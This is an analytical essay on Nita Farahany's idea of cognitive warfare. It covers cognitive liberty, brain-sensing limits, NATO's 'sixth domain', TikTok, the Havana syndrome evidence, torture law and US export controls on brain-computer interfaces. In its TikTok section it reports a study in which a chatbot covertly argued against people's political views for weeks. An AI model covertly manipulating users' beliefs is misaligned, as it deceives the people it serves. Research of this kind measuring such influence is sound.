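# Nita Farahany on cognitive warfare, Havana syndrome and national-security neurotechnology

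## What Farahany means by cognitive warfare

Nita Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who studies the law and ethics of neurotechnology, the devices and software that record, interpret or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. She served on President Obama's bioethics commission from 2010 to 2017. Her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, published in March 2023, first covers how people, companies and governments can already track and decode brain activity, then how they can change it, from enhancing their own brains to manipulating or attacking someone else's. In the book and in later talks and interviews, she has argued that governments now treat the human brain as a military target. She calls this cognitive warfare, a term she took from military writers and uses to cover much more than propaganda.

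Farahany bases her argument on a right she calls cognitive liberty. In Farahany and Grimm (2024), *The Battle for Your Brain*, an interview with the retired judge Paul Grimm in the journal Judicature, she defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experience. It has three parts: mental privacy, which protects information in the brain from others; freedom of thought, which bars others from intercepting, manipulating or punishing what a person is thinking; and self-determination, which lets people learn about their own brains and change them if they wish. Only freedom of thought is absolute, and she defines it narrowly. She told the ethicist Wendell Wallach in a Carnegie Council podcast that the other two give way to strong enough public interests, and that states always make exceptions for the military and national security. Cognitive liberty as she describes it would therefore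 protect a civilian using a headset more than it would restrain an army.

Farahany dates her use of the phrase "cognitive liberty" to 2012, but the phrase is older. Wallach recalled Wrye Sententia campaigning for cognitive liberty about twenty years before the podcast. Other legal scholars have their own versions of the idea. *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites Jan-Christoph Bublitz, who in 2013 described a right to determine for oneself what is on, and in, one's mind.

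### What a brain sensor can read

How alarming this seems depends partly on what the sensors pick up. Brain cells give off tiny electrical discharges when they fire. When very many fire at once, electrodes on the scalp or in the ear can record the combined activity using electroencephalography, or EEG. Farahany distinguishes between recording the signal and working out what it means. The recording is noisy because nods, blinks and muscle twitches register on the same electrodes. Software now handles this noise better than it did because engineers can train it to recognise a blink.

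Wearable EEG is good at detecting broad mental states; Farahany lists fatigue, attention, engagement, boredom and frustration. It can also detect when someone recognizes something. The brain responds to a familiar sight with a characteristic signal, the P300, before the person is conscious of it, so an interrogator can show a suspect a detail from the police file and look for that signal. She also describes an experiment in which researchers flashed numbers at gamers wearing headsets, too briefly for them to notice, and inferred their PINs and postal addresses. She says the accuracy was high, but she calls the work a proof of concept that needs many replications, and she knew of only a few such studies.

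Farahany told Wallach that a couple of sensors in each ear cannot read a person's inner monologue, and that she doubted they ever would. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands or data for a machine, and some designs also stimulate the brain. In a radio interview, WBUR's *Battle for your brain* (2023), Farahany said that only implanted devices decode speech at all well in real time, and that words a person means to send are easier to decode than private thought.

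By 2024 she had changed her mind. She told Grimm that researchers had since used generative AI to decode whole sentences of what people were thinking or imagining. In the book she had been careful to write that this was not mind reading, but she no longer thought that was true. In the same answer, she said that consumer EEG was still worse at decoding words and images than brain states, though she expected that gap to close quickly. The main study she describes relied on GPT-1, an early language model, and appears to be a University of Texas experiment whose volunteers lay in fMRI scanners, large machines that track blood flow in the brain. The advance was real, but it was made with equipment that cannot fit into earbuds.

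### One term for three threats

In the Carnegie Council podcast, Farahany divides cognitive warfare into three categories. The first is influence campaigns, meaning propaganda and disinformation. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled voters from their personal data. The second is brain interfaces, which armed forces fund to enhance their own soldiers. A hostile state might also use the interfaces to collect data from wearers or interfere with them. The third, which she calls "the scariest category of all", is weapons that injure or disable the brain. Here she mentions the claims about Havana syndrome, an illness of disputed cause among US and Canadian officials.

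Grouping these activities makes some sense because each takes away some of a person's control over their own mind, so one right can protect against all of them. They are also connected in practice. For example, a sensor that recorded how a viewer felt about every clip would make an influence campaign more precise.

Her own example of that connection is less convincing than it first looks. Someone watches TikTok while wearing brain-sensing earbuds, which send the viewer's emotional reactions to the app, and the app responds with clips chosen to please or enrage. Farahany presents this as a device that both reads from the brain and writes to it, but all the writing happens through the screen. Without the earbuds, this would be an ordinary influence campaign working from somewhat poorer information. The information might not be much poorer, since she also told Wallach that a person's behaviour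 on TikTok may currently reveal more about their mind than the earbuds would.

The larger problem with the single term is that people use evidence for one activity to support claims about another. Online propaganda by states is not evidence that any of them can injure a brain from a distance, and heavy spending on BCIs, for patients or pilots, does not show that a government can alter a stranger's thoughts through a headband. The activities also need different remedies. Limits on propaganda raise free speech problems, while headsets are mostly a data protection issue. Weapons fall under the law of armed conflict, and Farahany wants a revised law on psychological torture to cover them too.

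Military writers have the same trouble with the term. In NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the office of the alliance's Chief Scientist, cognitive warfare can use any means, need not target a specific audience, and need not have an outcome that the attacker knows in advance. This breadth makes it hard to say what would count as an attack failing, or even as no attack taking place. Deppe and Schaal (2024) accuse NATO of "conceptual stretching", a criticism that ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* brings to a wider audience. A contributor to Small Wars Journal (January 2026), however, urged the Pentagon to adapt NATO's definition to American needs because it reaches beyond psychological operations and cyber warfare.

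### Where the "sixth domain" comes from

NATO plans its operations in five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Farahany opened a talk at Duke's national security law conference by declaring that a sixth "has arrived". Extracts in Duke University's *Prof. Nita Farahany on “The Battle for Your Brain”* show that she supported this claim by quoting what she called a recent NATO-funded report. According to the quotation, the brain will be the battlefield of this century, humans are the contested domain, and future conflicts will probably begin digitally, among the people, before they turn physical.

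The words come from du Cluzel (2020), a 45-page study that François du Cluzel wrote for the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for developing the alliance's future forces. The command sponsored the study, but according to a disclaimer near the front, its views come from discussions on the hub's forums and may not be quoted as official statements. Farahany read out sentences from three separate pages as one passage. In the battlefield line, du Cluzel was quoting James Giordano, an American neuroscientist who has written about neuroweapons for more than a decade.

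She next says that NATO had "until recently" divided war into five domains. This closely resembles a sentence in Consortium News' *NATO's Plans to Hack Your Brain* (2021), an article hostile enough to call the alliance a "military cartel". She may have learned of the study partly through such press coverage. Even according to that article, NATO was only "discussing" a sixth domain.

Du Cluzel was asked to give the command arguments for or against recognising the human mind as an operational domain. He recommended what he called the Human Domain, because he found "cognitive domain" too restrictive. He argued that people are the main vulnerability of any force and that NATO's adversaries already understand this. A formal declaration, he said, would alert the member states that did not, while delay might leave the alliance ready only for the last war. Much of this is an argument for getting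 an institution's attention, not a finding about how wars now work. The evidence is also thin in places. For example, du Cluzel gives no source where he writes that a growing arsenal of "neuro-weapons" already targets military personnel.

NATO did not follow the advice. The Chief Scientist's report describes the Human Domain as a suggestion the hub made in 2020. It treats cognition as an effect that cuts across the five existing domains, and says it is not recognised as a separate one. The report carries its own disclaimer, but NATO Allied Command Transformation, which paid for du Cluzel's study, also writes of a cognitive "dimension". NATO has still taken up cognitive warfare as a subject. Since 2022 its science organisation has set up 20 research activities on it, with more than 200 experts. NATO has also approved a Cognitive Warfare Concept, whose definition, quoted in Small Wars Journal,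 begins with "the fight for cognitive superiority". Some commentators still use the phrase "sixth domain". Devidal (2026), writing in *Cognitive warfare* as a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, used it to describe how militaries frame human cognition.

Farahany also cites China in support of her view. She said on WBUR that China had declared very clearly that "the sixth domain of warfare is the human brain". Asked about this on the same programme, Margaret Kosal, who teaches international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, confirmed that the People's Liberation Army has a sixth war-fighting domain. But she called it the cognitive domain and said that its biggest part is information warfare, including disinformation, traditional propaganda and use of the internet. The domain can also include efforts aimed at the brain itself. Josh Baughman and Peter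 W. Singer, quoted in The Daily Economy's *TikTok Can Be Bad For Us, But Banning It Would Be Worse*, similarly report that the Chinese military ranks cognitive warfare with air, sea and space, and regards social media platforms as its main battlefield.

There is a case for Farahany's broader reading, because Chinese doctrine is similarly broad. In *China's Focus on the Brain Gives it an Edge in Cognitive Warfare*, Mantua describes a Chinese framework with two parts. The first, "subliminal cognition", is in her view a playbook for information operations. The second, "cognition", covers technology for measuring brain signals, physically interfering with the brain (including with microwaves) and strengthening the minds of China's own troops, which is nearly the same as Farahany's list. Du Cluzel also quotes the Chinese military writer He Fuchu predicting that the brain will become "a new combat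 space". But the framework doesn't establish which of these technologies exist as working equipment, and Mantua's example of brain weapons in use is a hypothetical invasion of Taiwan. She considers online information threats the most blatant and damaging form of cognitive warfare at present.

Giordano returned to the question in August 2026 in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, written with Robert Schmidle, a retired Marine Corps general. They argue that the brain is emerging as a battlespace and that the US Department of War should set up a permanent centre to study it. But they also state that most current cognitive warfare works indirectly, through news, social networks and recommendation algorithms. They write that new technology is making direct methods, such as drugs or directed energy, more feasible, but that "limitations remain". About three years earlier, Farahany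 had told her Duke audience that the contest had already become much broader than an informational war.

Giordano is not an independent check on the 2020 study. He mentions in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (Giordano, 2026) that he has worked on NATO's cognitive warfare research since 2018, and du Cluzel's bibliography lists one of his essays. This arguably makes the concession more telling, because he and Schmidle have good reason to emphasize direct attacks on the brain and still put information first.

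### TikTok and the evidence on persuasion

If most cognitive warfare works through information, the most important part of Farahany's case today is her argument about TikTok. She argues, roughly, that the app's algorithm observes what a user watches and, within minutes to hours, gets better at inferring that person's preferences, desires and biases. It sorts users into segments and shows each more of what they already respond to. In her account, users come to believe that the world is full of whatever they were inclined to notice, and their views shift without anybody having argued with them.

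So far this could describe any large platform, and Farahany says much the same of autoplay and like buttons. TikTok becomes a security matter because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. On WBUR she worried that the app could shape American minds and gather biometric data and precise profiles of American citizens. At Duke she added that a Chinese-made headband collects brain recordings together with what is on the wearer's screen, so investigators should also ask whether people use it while watching TikTok. Her Guardian article *Congress Is Right to Want to Curtail Tiktok's Power and Influence* (Farahany, 2024) backed the legislators. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, raised similar concerns in a paper on how TikTok serves Beijing as a "strategic tool" and how Chinese influence operations use cognitive warfare tactics.

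The usual reply is that nobody has shown that TikTok poses a unique threat. Schneier on Security's *Banning TikTok* (2023) accepts that ByteDance is "shady" and operates at the pleasure of the Chinese government, but points out that Facebook, Instagram and many smaller apps also collect extreme amounts of data. This addresses the worry about profiles better than the worry about influence, because the Chinese government does not control Facebook.

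Public accusations about influence have mostly concerned what Beijing could do. Barrett (2026), reviewing a book on TikTok by the journalist Emily Baker-White, recalls that members of Congress and Biden officials alleged in 2022 that China could manipulate the app to spy, censor and spread propaganda. Baker-White's reporting that year cast doubt on TikTok's assurances that it kept American users' data away from its parent company. In a 2025 ruling quoted by The Daily Economy, the Supreme Court found the government's concerns about data collection and ties to a foreign adversary "well-supported". All of this bears on Beijing's access and leverage, but Farahany's interviews contain no evidence that Beijing manipulated American feeds and thereby changed American opinion.

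In January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. For users in the United States, this weakens the argument for treating TikTok as a matter of warfare. It does not affect Farahany's concerns about the algorithm. To address those, she has praised the European rules that led TikTok and Meta to let people opt out of personalised recommendations, which work the same way whoever owns the company.

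Farahany's argument requires that software can quietly change what people believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using 3,160 people and a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

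These results fit poorly with Farahany's concern. AI seems to persuade very well when it argues openly, but she fears slow, hidden influence, and the slow, hidden treatment had almost no effect. One point could matter in a close election if it held across millions of voters, but it is far from an algorithm becoming somebody's "entire world".

Neither experiment measures the effect of a recommendation feed, though. A chatbot used to persuade argues for a position, whereas a feed selects which of other people's videos a user sees, on every subject and possibly for years. That selection may change what seems popular or urgent to users without changing their opinion on any particular policy. Friends who see the same videos may also influence one another, which a study of separate individuals would miss. It is equally possible that a feed has less effect than a chatbot, since users can scroll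 past whatever bores them. To test Farahany's claim directly, researchers would have to tilt the feeds of some randomly chosen users towards a foreign government's line, leave the others alone, and compare the two groups' opinions months later.

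## Havana syndrome and weapons aimed at the brain

Farahany spoke about brain weapons twice in March 2023, in the week her book came out. She mentioned "Havana syndrome claims" to the Carnegie Council, along with claims that some countries are developing electromagnetic weapons to "take out brains". She said on WBUR that the intelligence community had by then largely dismissed the idea that foreign adversaries were behind the cases, but that there was still a lot of worry about microwave or electromagnetic devices aimed at people's heads. She took the possibility of attacks on American officials seriously as a matter of national security, without claiming that any had happened.

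In her Duke talk, according to the university's extracts, she went further and urged her audience to prepare for "the targeting of the human brain that is already happening". Her idea of cognitive warfare includes propaganda, so her claim could be true even if no brain weapon exists. But a few sentences earlier she had contrasted painless ways of changing minds with targeting the brain "to disable it and causing headaches". Headaches are one of the main complaints in Havana syndrome, and a listener could easily have concluded that such attacks had taken place.

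Whether a weapon caused Havana syndrome depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether the officials are ill, whether a device that could make them ill exists, and whether somebody used one on them.

### What the doctors found

The first cases came from Havana in late 2016, when American diplomats reported vertigo and extreme headaches. Some also described a sudden loud noise or pressure that seemed to come from one direction. In February 2018, University of Pennsylvania doctors described 21 of these patients in the medical journal JAMA. The doctors had examined them, on average, more than six months after the incidents, and most still had trouble with balance, thinking, sleep or vision. The study had no comparison group. Skeptic's *Selling Fear and Half-Truths*, an attack on the weapon theory, recounts that the neurologist Robert Baloh reviewed the manuscript for the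 journal, called its claims "science fiction" and advised the editors to reject it. News reports of brain damage had relied on leaks about changes in the patients' white matter, the brain's wiring. In the published paper, the rate of such changes was within the normal range.

A second JAMA paper, in 2019, did have a comparison group. The researchers scanned 40 patients and 48 healthy people and found average differences in brain structure, which the lead author called "jaw-dropping". But 12 of the patients had a history of concussion before the incidents and none of the comparison group did, so at least some of the differences may have existed before the illness.

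In 2020 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, led by the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, reviewed the possible causes for the State Department. It judged directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy to be the most plausible, especially where the illness began with those sudden, directional sensations, but it had no radiation measurements from any incident. According to Skeptic, the committee also said it could not assess social contagion, one of the main rival explanations, because it lacked data on how the first cases spread.

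The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported the largest studies in March 2024. One team compared MRI scans of 81 people who had reported incidents with scans of 48 matched controls, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. Another team gave clinical tests to 86 patients and 30 people in similar jobs. The two groups performed similarly on most measures, including hearing, vision and thinking, but the patients had more fatigue, depression, post-traumatic stress and balance problems. Doctors diagnosed 24 of the 86 patients with a functional neurological disorder, in which the nervous system works badly without visible structural damage. Such disorders can follow physical injury as well as stress, so the diagnosis does not establish the cause.

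The patients are ill, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it. According to figures cited in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), 334 Americans had qualified for treatment in the military health system by 2024.

The cause is much harder to learn from these studies. A case report can describe an illness in detail, but researchers can't identify what produced it without some way to tell exposed people from unexposed ones. Nobody had a working radiation monitor beside the patients when their symptoms began, so researchers grouped people by what they reported. Such a group could include people with migraines or inner-ear disease, people alarmed by a colleague's story and, possibly, a few victims of an attack. If five of the 81 people in the NIH imaging study had been attacked, their scans would barely have changed the average. The NIH results are therefore strong evidence against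 a shared brain injury among people who reported incidents, but much weaker evidence against a handful of real attacks.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

The CIA published interim findings in January 2022 that suggested a worldwide campaign by an adversary was unlikely. According to Fortune (2022), the agency kept about two dozen unexplained cases open. That same year, a separate panel of experts advising the intelligence agencies, also led by Relman, concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some incidents.

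In March 2023 most agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said in ODNI's *DNI Statement on the Intelligence Community Assessment on AHIs* (2023) that the symptoms probably came from existing conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors. (AHI stands for anomalous health incident, the official term.) She also said that later medical and technical work had not supported investigators' assumptions about the first cases in Cuba. Farahany had this finding in mind when she spoke on WBUR about two weeks later.

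The agencies revisited the question in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), and two changed their judgments. Five still thought it very unlikely that a foreign actor was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. One now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon to harm a small number of the people who reported incidents. Another saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had deployed it in these cases. Both had low confidence in their new judgments, which they based on new reporting that foreign directed-energy research was making progress, not on new information about any particular victim. All the agencies agreed that years of spying and investigation had produced no compelling report tying a foreign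 actor to any specific incident.

The agencies could not rule out a small number of attacks because they had not been able to examine every location. Five of them thought an attacker would more likely have used something well understood, such as an acoustic device or an incapacitating chemical, than a new kind of weapon. Analysts new to the subject also worked out how the assessment could be wrong. In one scenario, the early incidents had natural causes, and the resulting alarm gave an adversary the idea of building a harassment device.

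Tulsi Gabbard rescinded both assessments in June 2026, shortly before she was due to leave office as Director of National Intelligence. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that Gabbard's office issued a memo accusing the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative views and relying on an "ethically flawed medical study". A subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee had complained in December 2024 that the agencies obstructed its own inquiry.

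The most damaging accusation in the memo is that the agencies limited their collection of intelligence and then relied on the absence of evidence. Finding nothing means little unless the search was thorough. A former CIA officer who worked on the investigation told CBS that his unit understood its job was to "bring down the temperature" at headquarters. Lillis reports, however, that William Burns, the CIA director at the time, initially expected to find Russia responsible and changed his view as his analysts repeatedly failed to find definitive evidence. Burns has denied a cover-up.

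The complaint about the medical study is weaker. It probably refers to the NIH research, which NIH stopped in August 2024 after an internal inquiry found that some participants had felt coerced into joining. This is a serious ethical failure, but it does not change what the scans recorded. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, also objected that the 2023 assessment mischaracterised his agency's work, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

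Withdrawing a finding that attacks were very unlikely does not establish that any happened. Lillis wrote that it was unclear whether the recall would lead to a new investigation, although Gabbard's office had told CBS in March that it was conducting a comprehensive review. In July the Pentagon renamed its team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team and announced nearly $3 million in compensation. The new name suggests a cause, but the Pentagon announced no finding about one. Marschner (2026), in *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains*, reported that Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington, had been treating at least six new suspected patients since the summer, some of them senior officials. Officials have not confirmed the report.

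### The device

In January 2026 CNN reported that a division of the Department of Homeland Security had spent "eight figures" in Pentagon money on a device that produces pulsed radio waves. Officials disagreed about whether the device had anything to do with Havana syndrome. The next day the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to the department asking about the purchase.

The television programme 60 Minutes reported on 8 March that undercover agents bought the weapon in 2024 from a Russian criminal network for about $15 million (CBS News transcript, *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*). Three sources from different agencies described it as silent, small enough for one person to carry, and able to act through windows and interior walls. They said a military laboratory had tested it on rats and sheep for more than a year, causing injuries "consistent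 with those seen in humans". All the sources were anonymous, and the CBS team never saw the device.

If the description is accurate, it removes one objection to the microwave theory, which some CIA officials had dismissed because they believed a suitable weapon would have to be as large as a truck. Scientists have known since the 1960s that pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks or buzzing inside the head, so a beam could produce some of the sensations that patients describe. But it is disputed whether pulses too weak to heat tissue can do lasting harm. The National Intelligence Council noted that most laboratory work had found no harmful effects, while a few recent studies had produced mixed preliminary results.

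The animal tests could help, but not as CBS reported them. The NIH teams found no consistent injury in the people, so it is hard to know what human injury the animals' injuries were supposed to match. CBS also didn't report how strong the exposure was, how far the animals were from the device, or what the same examination found in unexposed animals. A powerful enough beam would injure a sheep at close range, but that would be little evidence that a device could injure a diplomat in an apartment.

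Skeptic makes several of these complaints and also finds it odd that gangsters could offer such a secret weapon for sale without Russian intelligence noticing. It adds that the producers of the CBS reports had a book on the subject to sell. That book is now out, and in an interview in WXXI News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), the host calls the book's evidence "convincing". The producers' financial interest is a reason to read their reporting closely, but it does not prove that the device is imaginary.

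Skeptic is wrong to treat the January 2025 assessment as having held up despite the discovery of the device. CNN dated the purchase to the last days of the Biden administration, and the agencies had chosen to consider only published laboratory findings, of which there were none about this device. Skeptic also accuses CBS of leaving out inconvenient facts, yet it describes the 2025 assessment without mentioning the two agencies that changed their positions.

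The device is relevant to whether a weapon could exist, but investigators would need evidence from the incidents themselves to show that somebody used one. The closest thing to that in the CBS report is a set of classified security videos. In one, according to people who described it to the programme, a man with a backpack enters a restaurant in Istanbul, and two FBI agents and their families all clutch their heads. In another, two people collapse on a staircase in the US embassy in Vienna. Footage of several people reacting at the same moment would be much better evidence than symptoms recalled months later. But until outsiders can see it, they cannot check what happened before and after, or whether the people were reacting to something ordinary.

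### Suggestion or microwaves

Baloh later wrote a book with the sociologist Robert Bartholomew arguing that Havana syndrome is largely a mass psychogenic illness, meaning real symptoms that spread through fear and expectation. The early history in Cuba supports this argument. An undercover officer in Havana, later nicknamed "patient zero", became convinced that a strange noise had made him ill. Fulton Armstrong, a former CIA analyst, said the man was "lobbying, if not coercing" colleagues to report symptoms. The officer played them a recording of the noise, which government scientists identified as crickets. Eight of the first patients made recordings, which also turned out to be of insects.

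The government then told staff around the world to watch for strange sounds and a list of symptoms that included headaches, dizziness, fatigue and poor concentration. More than 1,500 reports followed. Skeptic cites a survey in which the average person had five symptoms in any given week, and more than a third reported headaches or fatigue. With so many people watching for such common symptoms, we would expect many reports even if nobody had attacked anyone.

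A theory about how an illness spreads does a poor job of explaining the cases that started suddenly in people with no obvious link to the Havana group. Each of those cases could be attributed to some other condition, but then it becomes hard to say what would count against the theory. The recordings of crickets show that some people mistook insects for an attack, but they cannot show that everyone did, because a phone would not pick up a sound that microwaves create inside someone's head.

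Supporters of the directed-energy explanation cite Russian history. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Havana Syndrome* (2024) describes Soviet technical operations against the American embassy in Moscow that began in 1953 and continued for decades. Relman told CBS that his panels traced most research on the harmful effects of pulsed microwaves to the Soviet Union, where scientists had reported headaches, disorientation and loss of balance. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, placed members of a Russian military intelligence sabotage unit near several suspected attacks. One victim was an embassy official's wife in Tbilisi, who heard an acute ringing while taking laundry from the dryer in October 2021. Together with a portable device containing Russian parts, this evidence makes Russia a plausible culprit and perhaps points to a plausible means.

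The Insider's reporting does not include a measured exposure. Russian intelligence officers spend a lot of time near American officials as part of their job, so finding one near an incident means little unless we know how often they were nearby when nobody fell ill. The Insider's travel records would be far more persuasive if they showed the officers near patients more often than near healthy colleagues in the same cities.

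On the present evidence, ordinary illness and suggestion probably account for most of the reports. A few may still have been attacks, and the device makes that somewhat more plausible than it was when Farahany spoke in 2023. Her milder statement, that the cases had largely been dismissed but the worry remained, has held up better than her remark at Duke.

### Torture law and the military exception

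Farahany's legal proposals do not depend on who is right about Havana syndrome. At Duke she argued that the law of psychological torture has a gap, because some interrogators have acted on the principle that anything painless is not torture. The UN Convention against Torture leaves room for that reading because it defines torture as deliberately inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering, with official involvement. A device that gave a prisoner severe headaches could meet that definition, but one that made him docile, or changed his beliefs without his noticing, might not, since he would not suffer in any ordinary sense.

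She therefore wants international concepts of psychological torture, psychological harm and freedom of thought updated, though she did not say exactly where to draw the new lines. One model is the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture, adopted in 1985, which the United States has not joined. It covers methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality or reduce his mental capacities, even when they cause no pain. Similar wording would cover a weapon built to destroy mental functioning, but it would need careful limits, because doctors sometimes sedate violent patients against their will, which also reduces mental capacity.

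A wider definition would still leave the problem of proof. Michigan already bans harmful electromagnetic devices, with up to 15 years in prison for the basic offence. But *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* concedes that somebody still has to find the operator, and that the relevant records may be classified.

When Wallach interviewed Farahany for the Carnegie Council, he doubted that the US government, the European Union or NATO would accept limits on technology with military uses, whether for their own troops or against their enemies. Armed forces want to enhance soldiers, he said, and a soldier who knows that refusing will count against him cannot easily give free consent. It is also unclear whether the changes could be undone.

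Farahany called the concern fair. Her scheme already allows such exceptions to every part of cognitive liberty but freedom of thought, which protects only a core of "robust thought and images" in the mind. She still thinks default rules that favour ordinary people are worth having.

By that reasoning, a beam that causes vertigo may fall outside freedom of thought, because it does not read, change or punish anybody's thoughts. It would violate a person's self-determination over their brain, but the exceptions apply to that right, and security agencies are the most likely to want such a weapon. The CIA's MK-Ultra programme, which gave LSD to unwitting people in the 1950s and 1960s, grew partly out of fear that communist states had learned to control minds. CBS reported that Pentagon staff who had investigated the Havana cases have since moved to a unit that develops new weapons.

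Torture law is stricter than cognitive liberty on this point, because the UN convention rules out any justification for torture, including war and public emergency. If states agreed to treat the destruction of someone's mental functioning as torture, the military exception that Wallach worried about would not apply to it. For the same reason, governments with their own weapons programmes would probably fight hard over the definition.

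## US export controls on brain-computer interfaces and AI chips

The United States can impose export controls without the agreement of many other governments, which a new treaty definition of torture would need. It has used them against Chinese military research institutes since 2021. It has considered controls on brain-computer interfaces for longer than that but has not adopted them. The two measures are separate, though they can sound like one policy because Farahany brought up both in a single answer on WBUR.

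The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Some of these controls apply to items that BIS describes on its Commerce Control List, usually by technical measurements, and exporters need a licence to send those items to particular countries. Items include software and know-how as well as hardware. If an engineer in Utah shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, that counts in law as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

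BIS's Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with ordinary goods. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

### The search for a BCI control

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The bureau's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021) explains the process. Officials must consult the public and consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would actually limit its spread abroad. If BIS identifies a technology under this law, it must require a licence for exports to at least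 the countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, so BIS would have to require a licence for exports there of any brain-computer interface technology it identified.

Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational" technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually stopped distinguishing between them. Slides from the BIS *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023) give the example of four marine toxins. The toxins occur in nature, but new equipment makes them easier to purify for use in weapons, so either term could apply. According to the slides, a control must cover specific items with specific parameters, never a whole category of technology.

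BIS began, however, by asking for advice in November 2018 on 14 categories of technology, including robotics, hypersonics and BCIs. It divided BCIs into neural-controlled interfaces, mind-machine interfaces, direct neural interfaces and brain-machine interfaces, terms that mean more or less the same thing. About 13 of the comments it received dealt with BCIs. One commenter pointed out that the technology was already available in other countries. Another warned that strict controls would push research abroad, and cited the harm that earlier controls had done to American makers of commercial satellites and lidar. Others wanted the US government to agree on any controls with its allies first.

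In October 2021 BIS asked 12 questions about BCIs alone, including whether the United States was ahead, whether foreign companies already had commercial products, and whether algorithms were improving faster than sensors. It also asked whether controls on software would affect American leadership differently from controls on hardware. Another question, close to Farahany's own concerns, was whether somebody could hack or manipulate BCI data to influence the user. BIS noted that an estimated 15 to 30 per cent of people could not produce brain signals robust enough to operate a BCI.

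Most of the replies described BCIs as medical and opposed controls, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS received few replies, so it held a two-day conference in Washington in February 2023.

Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* gives the fullest account of the argument. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contrasted research on the paralysing disease ALS with people who were "thinking superman in combat". He said the government might have to regulate some part of the science, but he did not yet know what BIS would do. His deputy assistant secretary, Matt Borman, said any control would cover only a "slice" of the technology. He compared it to a 2020 control on software for analysing geospatial imagery, which BIS had written instead of trying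 to control AI in general. Thea Kendler, another Commerce official, had argued the previous May that nobody could reject export controls outright when the technology had such potential for "nefarious uses", according to Bloomberg's *Brain-Computer Interface Companies Are Wary of Regulation* (2023).

Jen French, who has tetraplegia and uses an implant to move her paralysed muscles, urged officials not to fall for hype about human augmentation. Companies were more worried about staff. Marcus Gerhardt, chief executive of the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, said everything his company had done relied heavily on Chinese citizens doing research in the United States. Matt Angle of Paradromics, another implant maker, thought anything that kept the best foreign researchers away would be a terrible idea. Gerhardt also told the conference that losing access to Chinese chip factories would ruin the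 industry. An export control would still allow companies to buy from those factories, but sending them a controlled design would count as an export.

These companies had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but the objection about researchers is serious. A deemed-export rule could slow American laboratories immediately, while its later effect on the Chinese military is uncertain. The officials' case was also incomplete. Estevez said BIS was still trying to understand which aspects of BCIs would give an adversary an advantage, which it would need to know before writing a control.

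Nearly four years later, there is still no BCI-specific export control. Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race* (2026) found that BIS had not finalised a rule, and the major rule that BIS issued in November 2026 concerns chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes controls on BCIs as proposed "but not yet finalized". This makes them sound closer than they are, because the 2021 notice contained questions and no draft control. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from a national security commission on biotechnology, does not recommend a control.

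The lack of a rule does not mean that BIS has decided BCIs are harmless. It had issued more than 40 controls on other emerging technologies by the time of the conference, so it may have found BCIs harder to define. BIS has also done comparatively little since then, for most of President Trump's second term up to mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

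### The December 2021 listing

On 17 December 2021, BIS added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes to the Entity List. The institutes work on subjects such as toxicology, radiation medicine, microbiology, bioengineering, blood transfusion and veterinary research, and none has neuroscience in its name. Exporters now need a licence to send the academy or these institutes anything that US export rules cover, and BIS's default is to refuse.

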